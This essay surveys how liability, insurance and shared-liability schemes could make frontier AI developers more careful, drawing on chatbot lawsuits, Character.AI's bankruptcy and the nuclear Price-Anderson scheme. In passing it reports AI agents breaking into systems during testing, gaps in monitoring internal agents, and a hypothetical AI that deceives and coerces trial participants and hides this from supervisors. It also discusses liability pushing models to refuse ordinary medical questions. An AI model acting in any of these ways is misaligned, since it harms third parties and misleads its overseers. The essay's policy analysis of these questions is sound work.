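These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures on its users and models to every other chatbot. The researchers put the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation at only about 59%. Still, a government that relied on the database's 77 entries would have misjudged the trend.

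News databases can also mislead about when incidents happened and how many there were. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a machine-written entry dated 1 September that combines three break-ins that took place between April and July.

Reporting is still useful. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm, so governments need a way to learn about harms that occur after release. A single detailed report can help with this even if the total number of reports means little. For example, one disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its records.

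Where total counts matter, developers could publish the number of uses alongside the number of incidents. This would help more with accidents than with deliberate attacks. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks, they could not tell whether the danger was rising or falling, because attackers do not disclose their activity and failed attacks often go unreported.

### Models used inside the company

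The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so monitoring customers would not have caught it. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that developers may use their best models internally for long periods, with wide permissions, without regulators seeing any of it. They compare this with Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance procedures hid serious safety problems and people practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The on-call decision of 27 June may have been an honest mistake, but a company under pressure to finish its next model has a reason to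 make such mistakes more often.

Outside reviewers can correct what a company says about itself. In November 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This correction came about three months after the original report, and outsiders could not check most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

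In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The UK AI Security Institute found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A monitoring system that works well on this year's models could therefore fail on next year's, and the developer might not find out unless someone keeps testing it.

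## Would liability make AI developers more careful?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its monitoring misses has a reason to keep testing that monitoring. How strong that reason is depends on who can sue, what they have to prove and how courts set damages. American courts have only started to answer these questions for general-purpose AI.

### From duty to damages

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks an AI assistant for industrial software and uses it to shut down the cooling system at a chemical warehouse. The fire that follows does $10 million of damage to the workshop next door, and the police never find the criminal. One company trained the assistant's underlying model, another adapted it for industrial software, and a third sold it to factories. The workshop's owner sues all three for negligence.

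The owner must first show that the companies owed a duty of care. This should be fairly easy because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. The owner doesn't need a contract with any of the companies.

Someone who lost only money or suffered only distress would have more trouble suing the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. A human fraudster would be liable, but nobody can sue the software, and under existing law the developer has no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. He calls this gap the "remedial black hole" and wants judges to close it by requiring developers to take reasonable care that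 their models don't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

The jury then decides whether each company took reasonable care. The owner's lawyers would look for precautions that competitors took and these companies skipped, such as a classifier that blocks attacks on industrial controls. Breaking a safety statute meant to prevent this kind of harm is strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, while obeying one helps a company but does not fully protect it. The lawyers would also need an expert to explain the technology. Ramakrishnan warns that suitable experts may be scarce, because many independent testers used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access.

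Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The owner must show that a proper safeguard would have stopped the attack. The companies can reply that the criminal would have found another jailbreak or used another model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, expects plaintiffs to find it extremely difficult to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury.

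Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because judges often accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's crew member fell overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain chose not to search for him. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still awarded full damages.

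The companies would also argue that the criminal, not they, caused the fire. Courts tend to accept this argument if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Developers that publish warnings about hacking will struggle to claim they couldn't have foreseen it, but foreseeability is a flexible idea. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought the suits would be bad for society or too hard to manage. States have disagreed about gun manufacturers' liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they could disagree about AI developers' liability too.

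Suppose the owner wins, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the company that adapted the model and 20% to the seller. Weil explains in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that in most states the owner could collect the full $10 million from any one of them, which could then recover the other two companies' shares from them. In other states each company owes only its own share, so the owner would get $7 million if the company that adapted the model had gone bankrupt. The jury might instead find that only one company was careless. If that company had removed the safeguards, and the developer had no reason to distrust it, the developer would probably owe nothing.

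### Was it careless to build the model at all?

The developer might show that its safeguards were as good as any competitor's. The owner could then argue that the developer should never have built or released such a capable model, but a court may not consider that argument in a negligence case. As in Weil's example of the SUV driver, courts mostly judge how carefully people do something. Deciding whether an activity is worthwhile means weighing benefits to people who aren't part of the case, and judges often leave that to legislatures and social norms.

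Weil therefore expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety methods, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system given how little anyone knew about controlling it. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a plaintiff can't point to a precaution the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaks its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a stray cricket ball, a judge said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer tried to excuse a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have prevented it. The developers all said that they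 had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that admitted releasing a dangerous model because it couldn't make it any safer would expose itself to punitive damages.

He seems right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a model. But a frontier model that helps millions of people is not much like a drug that nobody should take, and courts sometimes refuse to hear claims that making a product was negligent in itself. A victim would probably do better arguing that the developer released a model too early than arguing that the developer should never have trained it.

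Strict liability would avoid the problem, but plaintiffs may struggle to get it. Even under product liability, which is nominally strict, a plaintiff who claims a design was flawed usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is much like proving negligence. Product liability also requires a sale or something similar, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally.

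The other possibility is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. Weil believes courts could extend the rule to AI without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to do so by default.

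### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first major group of suits against developers of general-purpose models concerns what chatbots said to vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product and let the case proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary decision.

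OpenAI has faced more suits of this kind. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued in August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more suits on one day that November. After a man killed his mother, her estate sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety tests to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that Raine was already mentally ill. The dispute is therefore over breach and causation, and neither side has asked the court to decide whether companies should build chatbots.

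Ramakrishnan thinks it should be easier to sue over obvious failures. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the jury should be free to infer that the developer was careless, even without other evidence. Courts already allow a similar inference when an ordinary product clearly malfunctions. Allowing it for AI would lower the cost of suing and so increase what victims could expect from a settlement.

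Plaintiffs in these cases at least have a conversation log linking a particular model to a particular person. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is harder, because a user's deliberate crime came between the model and the victims.

### New rules on who can sue

American legislators have proposed many changes to these rules, most of which would help plaintiffs.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
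|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Law | Stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| California SB 243 | Law | Lets people sue companion-chatbot companies over certain injuries |
| AI LEAD Act (Congress) | Introduced 2025 | Would create a federal right to sue developers, modelled on product liability |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Introduced 2025 | Would make developers liable for some wrongful acts by their models without proof of carelessness |
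| Michigan SB 760 | Introduced 2025 | Would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue, including for punitive damages |
| Florida SB 482 | Introduced 2026 | Would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation |
| RISE Act (Congress) | Introduced 2025 | Would limit suits against developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, under certain conditions |

The Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped to design, addresses a gap like the one Ramakrishnan describes. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer neglected. The bill would make the developer pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor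 any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

The European Union has kept one liability law and dropped a proposal for another. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

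The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it seems likely. The manufacturer's liability stays the same even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage.

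The workshop owner would still lose in Europe, because the directive covers only individuals and excludes property used solely for business. In most cases, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer surprised by its model's behaviour might use this defence, so even Europe's strict rule may not cover some of the failures that worry Weil most.

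### Charging for a near miss

Ordinary damages awards cannot address a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability to training and deploying systems with unpredictable abilities or uncontrollable goals, and to award punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that a much worse one was possible.

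His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The harm is not catastrophic, but the company has deployed a system that would deceive people, and the company could not have been confident that the deception would be limited to one drug trial.

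Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected loss, at the time the developer acted, from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the accident risk would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if halving the accident risk would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the accidents the model might cause.

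In an invented case, a developer's conduct creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage to one victim, and a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. *N* is 0.001% of $10 trillion, or $100 million. *C*ₜ is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, and *C*ₚ is $50 million, which is 100 times as large. With only one kind of accident, *E*ₚ and *E*ₐ are equal and cancel out. The victim receives punitive damages of $100 million × 100, or $10 billion. Before the accident, the developer had a 1% chance of paying this, so its expected payment was $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

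The calculation has to allow for the accident's probability, and Weil is inconsistent about this. He defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, but later treats it as the harm the system has actually done. If *C*ₜ is actual harm, it equals *C*ₚ and the award is only $100 million. The developer then expects to pay $1 million for a risk that costs society $100 million.

The same problem affects a worked version of the drug trial. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would award $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per patient. This equals the expected catastrophic loss, so it would be enough only if the smaller accident had been certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance, the award would have to be $20 billion.

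The last part of the formula makes the punitive award larger for more revealing accidents. Suppose the 1% accident risk in the invented case combines a 0.5% chance that the model deceives its operators and a 0.5% chance that it gets a drug dose wrong, each causing $50 million of damage. If *E*ₚ is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, the average is 0.6. The punitive award would be about $16.7 billion for deception and $3.3 billion for a dosing error. The developer would still expect to pay $100 million overall, but preventing deception would save it five times as much as preventing dosing errors.

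American law currently makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has also suggested that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. The ratio is 200 to one in both the invented case and Weil's drug trial. Courts never adopted even the simpler idea of multiplying damages when wrongdoers often escape liability, and Weil told Filan that he didn't expect judges to take his advice either. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, though the constitutional limit might remain.

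### Supporting role or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues believe that tort law should only supplement regulation. It could help fill the gap until meaningful regulation arrives. After that, it would give developers another reason to follow the rules, and a reason to do more than the rules require. They also think industry would find it harder to capture many courts in different states than a single regulator. In "Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance", Weil responds that liability should be the main way to govern AI and regulation should fill the gaps.

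Van der Merwe and colleagues say that liability can't deter harms larger than a company's assets. Weil would charge developers for the risk in advance, through awards for near misses. But the rarer the near misses, the larger each award has to be. If the accident in the invented case had a 0.1% chance of happening instead of 1%, the award would be $100 billion, and few developers could pay it. Weil's answer is reasonable for dangers that usually cause smaller accidents first, but van der Merwe and colleagues seem to be right about dangers that rarely do.

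Weil admits that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely, although he sees no strong reason to think they are. He adds that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them and take more care. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents suggest that autonomous models cause small accidents before large ones. It is harder to imagine a smaller harm that would lead to a lawsuit before a terrorist first succeeds in using AI to design a pathogen.

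Liability also depends on someone discovering the accident. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had expected punitive damages in the billions, it would have had a strong financial reason not to search its records. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and society relies on frontier developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Legislatures could make companies pay extra damages if they fail to investigate and disclose harm, or fail to hire independent evaluators, but he doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he argued that regulating AI through tort law was better than detailed rules, which might be premature. He now considers regulation urgent because dangerous abilities have started to emerge. The incentive not to investigate seems to be the most serious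 objection to relying mainly on liability, since larger awards would strengthen it.

Developers might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, training a model never to lie in drug trials might not stop it from lying elsewhere. *E*ₚ is meant partly to address this by reducing the award when preventing the accident would do little about the larger danger. But no one yet knows how to measure *E*ₚ reliably.

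Van der Merwe and colleagues question whether juries have the expertise to judge a developer's care. Weil's formula would make their task harder, because they would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Weil replies that regulators also need such estimates and have to make them before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. He doesn't think each award has to be accurate, as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction.

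He is right that regulators can't avoid the question, but the award would vary as widely as experts' estimates of the risk. In the invented case, an estimate of 0.0001% would produce an award of $1 billion, and an estimate of 0.01% an award of $100 billion. A developer can't plan sensibly around that range, and if it can't afford the larger awards, overestimates and underestimates no longer balance out. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with each item an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. This would leave less for the jury to decide, but Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that counting them all equally is arbitrary.

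A weaker objection is that lawsuits are slow and most settle without setting a precedent. Weil agrees that judges might move too slowly, so he wants legislatures to announce the liability rules before the first major case. Developers could then respond to what they expect to pay. This would largely solve the problem, but it would give up one of liability's advantages, which is that courts can apply it without waiting for politicians to agree.

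Liability can also make companies too careful. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it might make the model teach everyone less. It might also make the model refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of medicine, because a few people could use the answers to harm themselves. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although other people receive many of the benefits. Weil would keep liability and reward those benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies persuasively that a general grant for AI research would not make any particular answer about medicine less risky for the developer. Weil's case is stronger when the model itself misbehaves, as in the drug trial, because few people benefit from a model that deceives its supervisors.

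The argument doesn't cover harms that are hard to sue over, such as a disinformation campaign that affects an election, or one company's release that pressures a competitor into cutting corners. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with these.

### Evidence from medicine and product safety

All of these arguments assume that the threat of a lawsuit changes what people do. Medicine provides some of the best evidence, because American states have changed their malpractice rules at different times. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, hospital safety generally got worse in those states than in others. This suggests that the threat of larger damages had prevented some mistakes.

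Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found signs of unnecessary caution in American military hospitals, where serving members of the armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment but their family members could. Spending on hospital care was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The two studies are compatible, since the threat of a lawsuit can prevent some errors and also lead doctors to order pointless tests. Malpractice insurance complicates the comparison with AI, because it usually pays the damages for the doctor.

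Lawsuits have also exposed dangerous products. A study of American car recalls, which Ramakrishnan cites, found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start some of them. He also cites research suggesting that a lawsuit's damage to a company's reputation is often a stronger deterrent than the money. This may matter a great deal for AI developers, which need the trust of customers, staff and governments. The Raine complaint publicly accused OpenAI of rushing its testing long before any court could order the company to pay.

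Vaccines are the usual example of liability going too far. Lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production. After Congress protected manufacturers from most suits, research increased and several new vaccines gained approval. Frontier AI developers have more money than most vaccine makers had, and they would lose a larger market by leaving. They seem more likely to make their models refuse more questions, or to sell to businesses instead of consumers, than to withdraw their models completely.

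There is still little evidence from AI itself. Several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress, but they faced bad publicity and new laws as well as lawsuits, and nobody has separated the effects of the three. Ramakrishnan suggests that fear of lawsuits may be part of why AI companies take some dangers seriously, and mentions Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, although the company said it did this to help defenders.

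## Who pays when the damage exceeds what a developer owns?

A judgment-proof developer takes too little care because it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that its victims also go without full compensation. To show how large the damage could be, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States.

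A developer can run out of money long before that, as the families who sued Character.AI are finding out.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs chatbots that play invented characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. By then several families had sued it over their teenage children's suicides or self-harm.

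Legal costs contributed to the collapse, but the cost of running the service seems to have contributed more. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A company this short of money has little reason to spend on safety, because the same money might keep it operating for another month, and a court award would probably arrive after it had failed. This is true of any failing company, and no court has found that Character.AI underspent on safety for this reason.

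In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney bid another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Together, the bids would cover about six months of losses at the August rate. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

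The families probably can't recover anything from the buyer. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that the buyer's November contract also requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for users' earlier conversations with the service. If lawsuits followed the platform to its new owner, bidders would offer less and creditors would have less to share.

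That leaves the old company, which will hold the money from the sale. Bankruptcy law generally puts lenders with collateral first, followed by the lawyers and bankers who handle the case. People with injury claims normally share what remains with other unsecured creditors, such as unpaid suppliers. Suppose $30 million remains and unsecured claims, including any court awards to families, total $150 million. Each unsecured creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar. Nobody outside the case knows the real figure, and the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in mid-October did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

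The families' best hope of compensation is probably money from someone other than Character.AI. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists Google, its parent company Alphabet and Character.AI's two founders among the defendants expected to settle in January. The companies did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much Character.AI itself owed or whether it paid before October. Other families have sued since, according to *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a guide by Morgan & Morgan, a law firm that represents claimants. To collect from Google or the founders, these families would have to show that those defendants were responsible for their own child's injury. Victims of a start-up with no rich partner would not have a wealthy company like Google to pursue.

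By the end, Character.AI had stopped training its own large models and was adapting open-weight ones, so it was not a frontier developer. The leading developers are far richer, but much of their value comes from profits that investors expect them to make later. If a developer's model caused a catastrophe, those expectations could collapse just as the claims came due, so its valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

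### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance before they release a model. Victims' compensation would then depend on the size of the policy rather than on the developer's wealth. Insurance might also make the developer more careful, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to prevent one.

The hypothetical developer from earlier was worth $2 billion and refused to spend $50 million on safeguards that would halve a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If the law made it insure the full $10 billion, its premium would be $200 million without the safeguards and $100 million with them, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would then pay for the safeguards, because spending $50 million would save it $100 million in premiums.

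This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards are any good. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will save nothing by buying them. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than before, since the insurer would pay for the disaster and the developer would keep its $2 billion. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost.

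Trout expects insurance to reduce harm under two conditions. Something must already be making uninsured companies too careless, such as limited assets, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout. The insurer's efforts to reduce losses must then outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. An insurer has quite a few ways to do this:

- It can make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and set each developer's premium according to its own risk.
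- It can inspect the developer, insist on particular precautions or refuse cover.
- After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example through gross negligence.
- It can pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

Trout thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers already punish a company whose product often fails in small ways, so insurance adds less for those failures. He also acknowledges that insurers have often performed badly. Some have charged too little to win business from competitors, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

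His proposed mandate tries to avoid these failures. It would cover only a few major developers, and only for catastrophic risks. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could otherwise meet the requirement by promising to pay itself. Ideally, all of these developers would be covered by a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. With no competitors, it would have no reason to cut prices, and all of its members would benefit from any safety research it funded. But developers that own their insurer may also prefer lenient inspections, so someone would have to oversee it.

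Compulsory insurance could turn into a hard access limit. If no insurer would cover a model, its developer could not legally release it, and private companies rather than officials would have blocked it. Some people will see this as an advantage, because an insurer loses money if it is too lenient and loses business if it is too strict. But an insurer would not gain from a model's benefits to the public, so it might refuse to cover a model that most people would want.

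### What insurers cover now

Ordinary business liability policies cover accidents, and insurers can dispute whether harm from software is accidental. On 27 February 2026, a Delaware court ruled that a group of insurers did not have to defend Meta in thousands of lawsuits about harm to children from its social media platforms, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* (2026). The court reasoned that Meta had intended its design choices, such as maximising engagement, so the resulting harm was not an accident.

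The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions why a court should treat the intentional design of software differently from the intentional design of any other product. It also notes that the ruling covers only the insurers' duty to defend Meta, not their duty to pay any damages. That limit does little to help Meta, since the duty to pay is usually narrower than the duty to defend.

A chatbot developer could face the same argument, because it also chooses how its product behaves. In *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, another law firm, Saxe Doernberger & Vita, expects some insurers to argue that an injury came from the deliberate conduct of the person using the AI system. Policyholders can reply that the developer neither expected nor intended the harm, and that courts have accepted similar reasoning where a business carelessly failed to prevent someone else's crime.

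Insurers can also avoid the argument by excluding AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Some specialist cover is available, however. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool makes costly errors. Such policies might help a shop whose chatbot misquotes prices, but they do little for someone harmed by an engineered virus. Trout doubts that the market will create an insurer for such catastrophes unless governments intervene.

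### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier developers paying larger shares. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the American state funds through which insurance companies pay the claims of a failed insurer.

Suppose developer A owns $20 billion, B owns $50 billion and C owns $30 billion, and an administrator gives them risk scores of 2, 3 and 1. If one of them causes $60 billion of damage, it pays until its money runs out, and the other two split the remainder in proportion to their scores.

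| Who causes the damage | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| B | $6.7 billion | $50 billion | $3.3 billion |
| C | $12 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |

Without this rule, B would owe nothing if A had an accident, and might gain some of A's customers. With the rule, B could lose $30 billion, so it has to care how A tests its models. A and C have similar reasons to watch the other developers, and B and C have the most to fear from A because it has the least money.

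Suppose A has a 1% chance of causing the accident and could halve that chance for $150 million. A would save only $100 million in expected losses (0.5% of its $20 billion), so it would not spend the money on its own. But A's precaution would also save B $150 million and C $50 million. B could offer A $60 million towards the cost, on condition that an auditor checks the work. A would then spend $90 million to save $100 million, and B would spend $60 million to save $150 million.

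The rule gives the victims' interests to a few companies that can bargain with each other, which the victims could never do. It's a clever idea, but C benefits here without paying anything, and in a larger industry each company might wait for another to act. Companies would also have to let each other's auditors into their research, and they could disguise an attempt to slow down a competitor as a safety demand. Friedman would add an explicit exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety practices and audits without fear of prosecution, but this would also make it easier to disguise anticompetitive demands as safety measures.

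The responsible company would have to exhaust its own money before anyone else pays. This is Friedman's main answer to the objection that careless companies would rely on careful ones to pay for their damage. I see little wrong with it as far as incentives go. A loses its entire $20 billion whether or not B and C cover the rest, so the rule gives it no new reason to be careless. Friedman adds that the public already bears the cost when a developer can't pay, and that competitors are better able than the public to do something about it.

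Making a careful company pay for a careless one is still unfair, especially if the careful company saw the danger and could not stop it. Friedman suggests that officials set the shares using a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that greatly improved its safeguards would owe as much as before. The formula would reward care only if it also counted something like the results of outside audits.

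Friedman worries that if the responsible company must go bankrupt before its competitors pay, its staff and technology could end up with less scrupulous owners. Friedman therefore considers making competitors pay earlier in some cases, perhaps as a loan that the responsible company must repay. Character.AI's sale gives some idea of the risk when a developer changes hands. The company says that its buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards, but Rijo found no promise in the November contract to follow any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

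Pooling is also limited by the developers' combined assets. The three in the example own $100 billion between them, which would cover less than 1% of a disaster as costly as the pandemic. And as Friedman accepts, competitors have nothing to fear if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that insurance, promised up to $500 million of government money on top, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government money with payments from the operators.

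The system now combines insurance with shared liability:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The operator's private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments | The operators of all large reactors, wherever the accident happens | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% if needed for claims and legal costs |
| Anything more | Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed sum |

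With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and shared payments come to roughly $16 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. Trout finds that insurance works best alongside rules like this, or rules that make one party solely liable. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for another 40 years.

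The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the layer they covered, and no American accident has ever triggered the shared payments. Later that year the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. This looks a lot like the mutual watching Friedman hopes for, but the operators also feared tougher regulation and public hostility, so the shared payments may have had little to do with the decision to set up the institute.

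A larger accident would exhaust the American scheme's funds. In 2016 the Japanese government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up, at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. Not all of that would count as liability to third parties, but it is more than ten times what the American scheme could pay.

The Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If six companies had to raise $16 billion between them, each would owe about $2.7 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the total. The government would probably have to promise money of its own, as it did for nuclear accidents in 1957.

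Critics object that a government promise to cover the excess damage is a subsidy. They are right if the government charges nothing for it, since the developer then keeps the profits from a risky model while taxpayers cover its worst outcomes. A cap on liability is also a subsidy, but victims bear the uncovered loss. The best reply is that governments tend to rescue people after disasters anyway. Companies take bigger risks when they expect a bailout, which Trout calls "charity hazard". A government that announced its backstop in advance could at least charge developers for it and attach safety conditions. It might not charge enough, because developers would lobby for a low fee and voters would hardly notice the difference until something went wrong.

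### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually set prices by looking at past losses, but there have been no AI catastrophes, so the range of plausible prices is very wide. For $10 billion of cover, a 0.1% risk implies a premium of $10 million, and a 5% risk implies $500 million. An insurer that charges far too little may be unable to pay if a disaster happens, and it will also give the developer far too small a discount for better safeguards.

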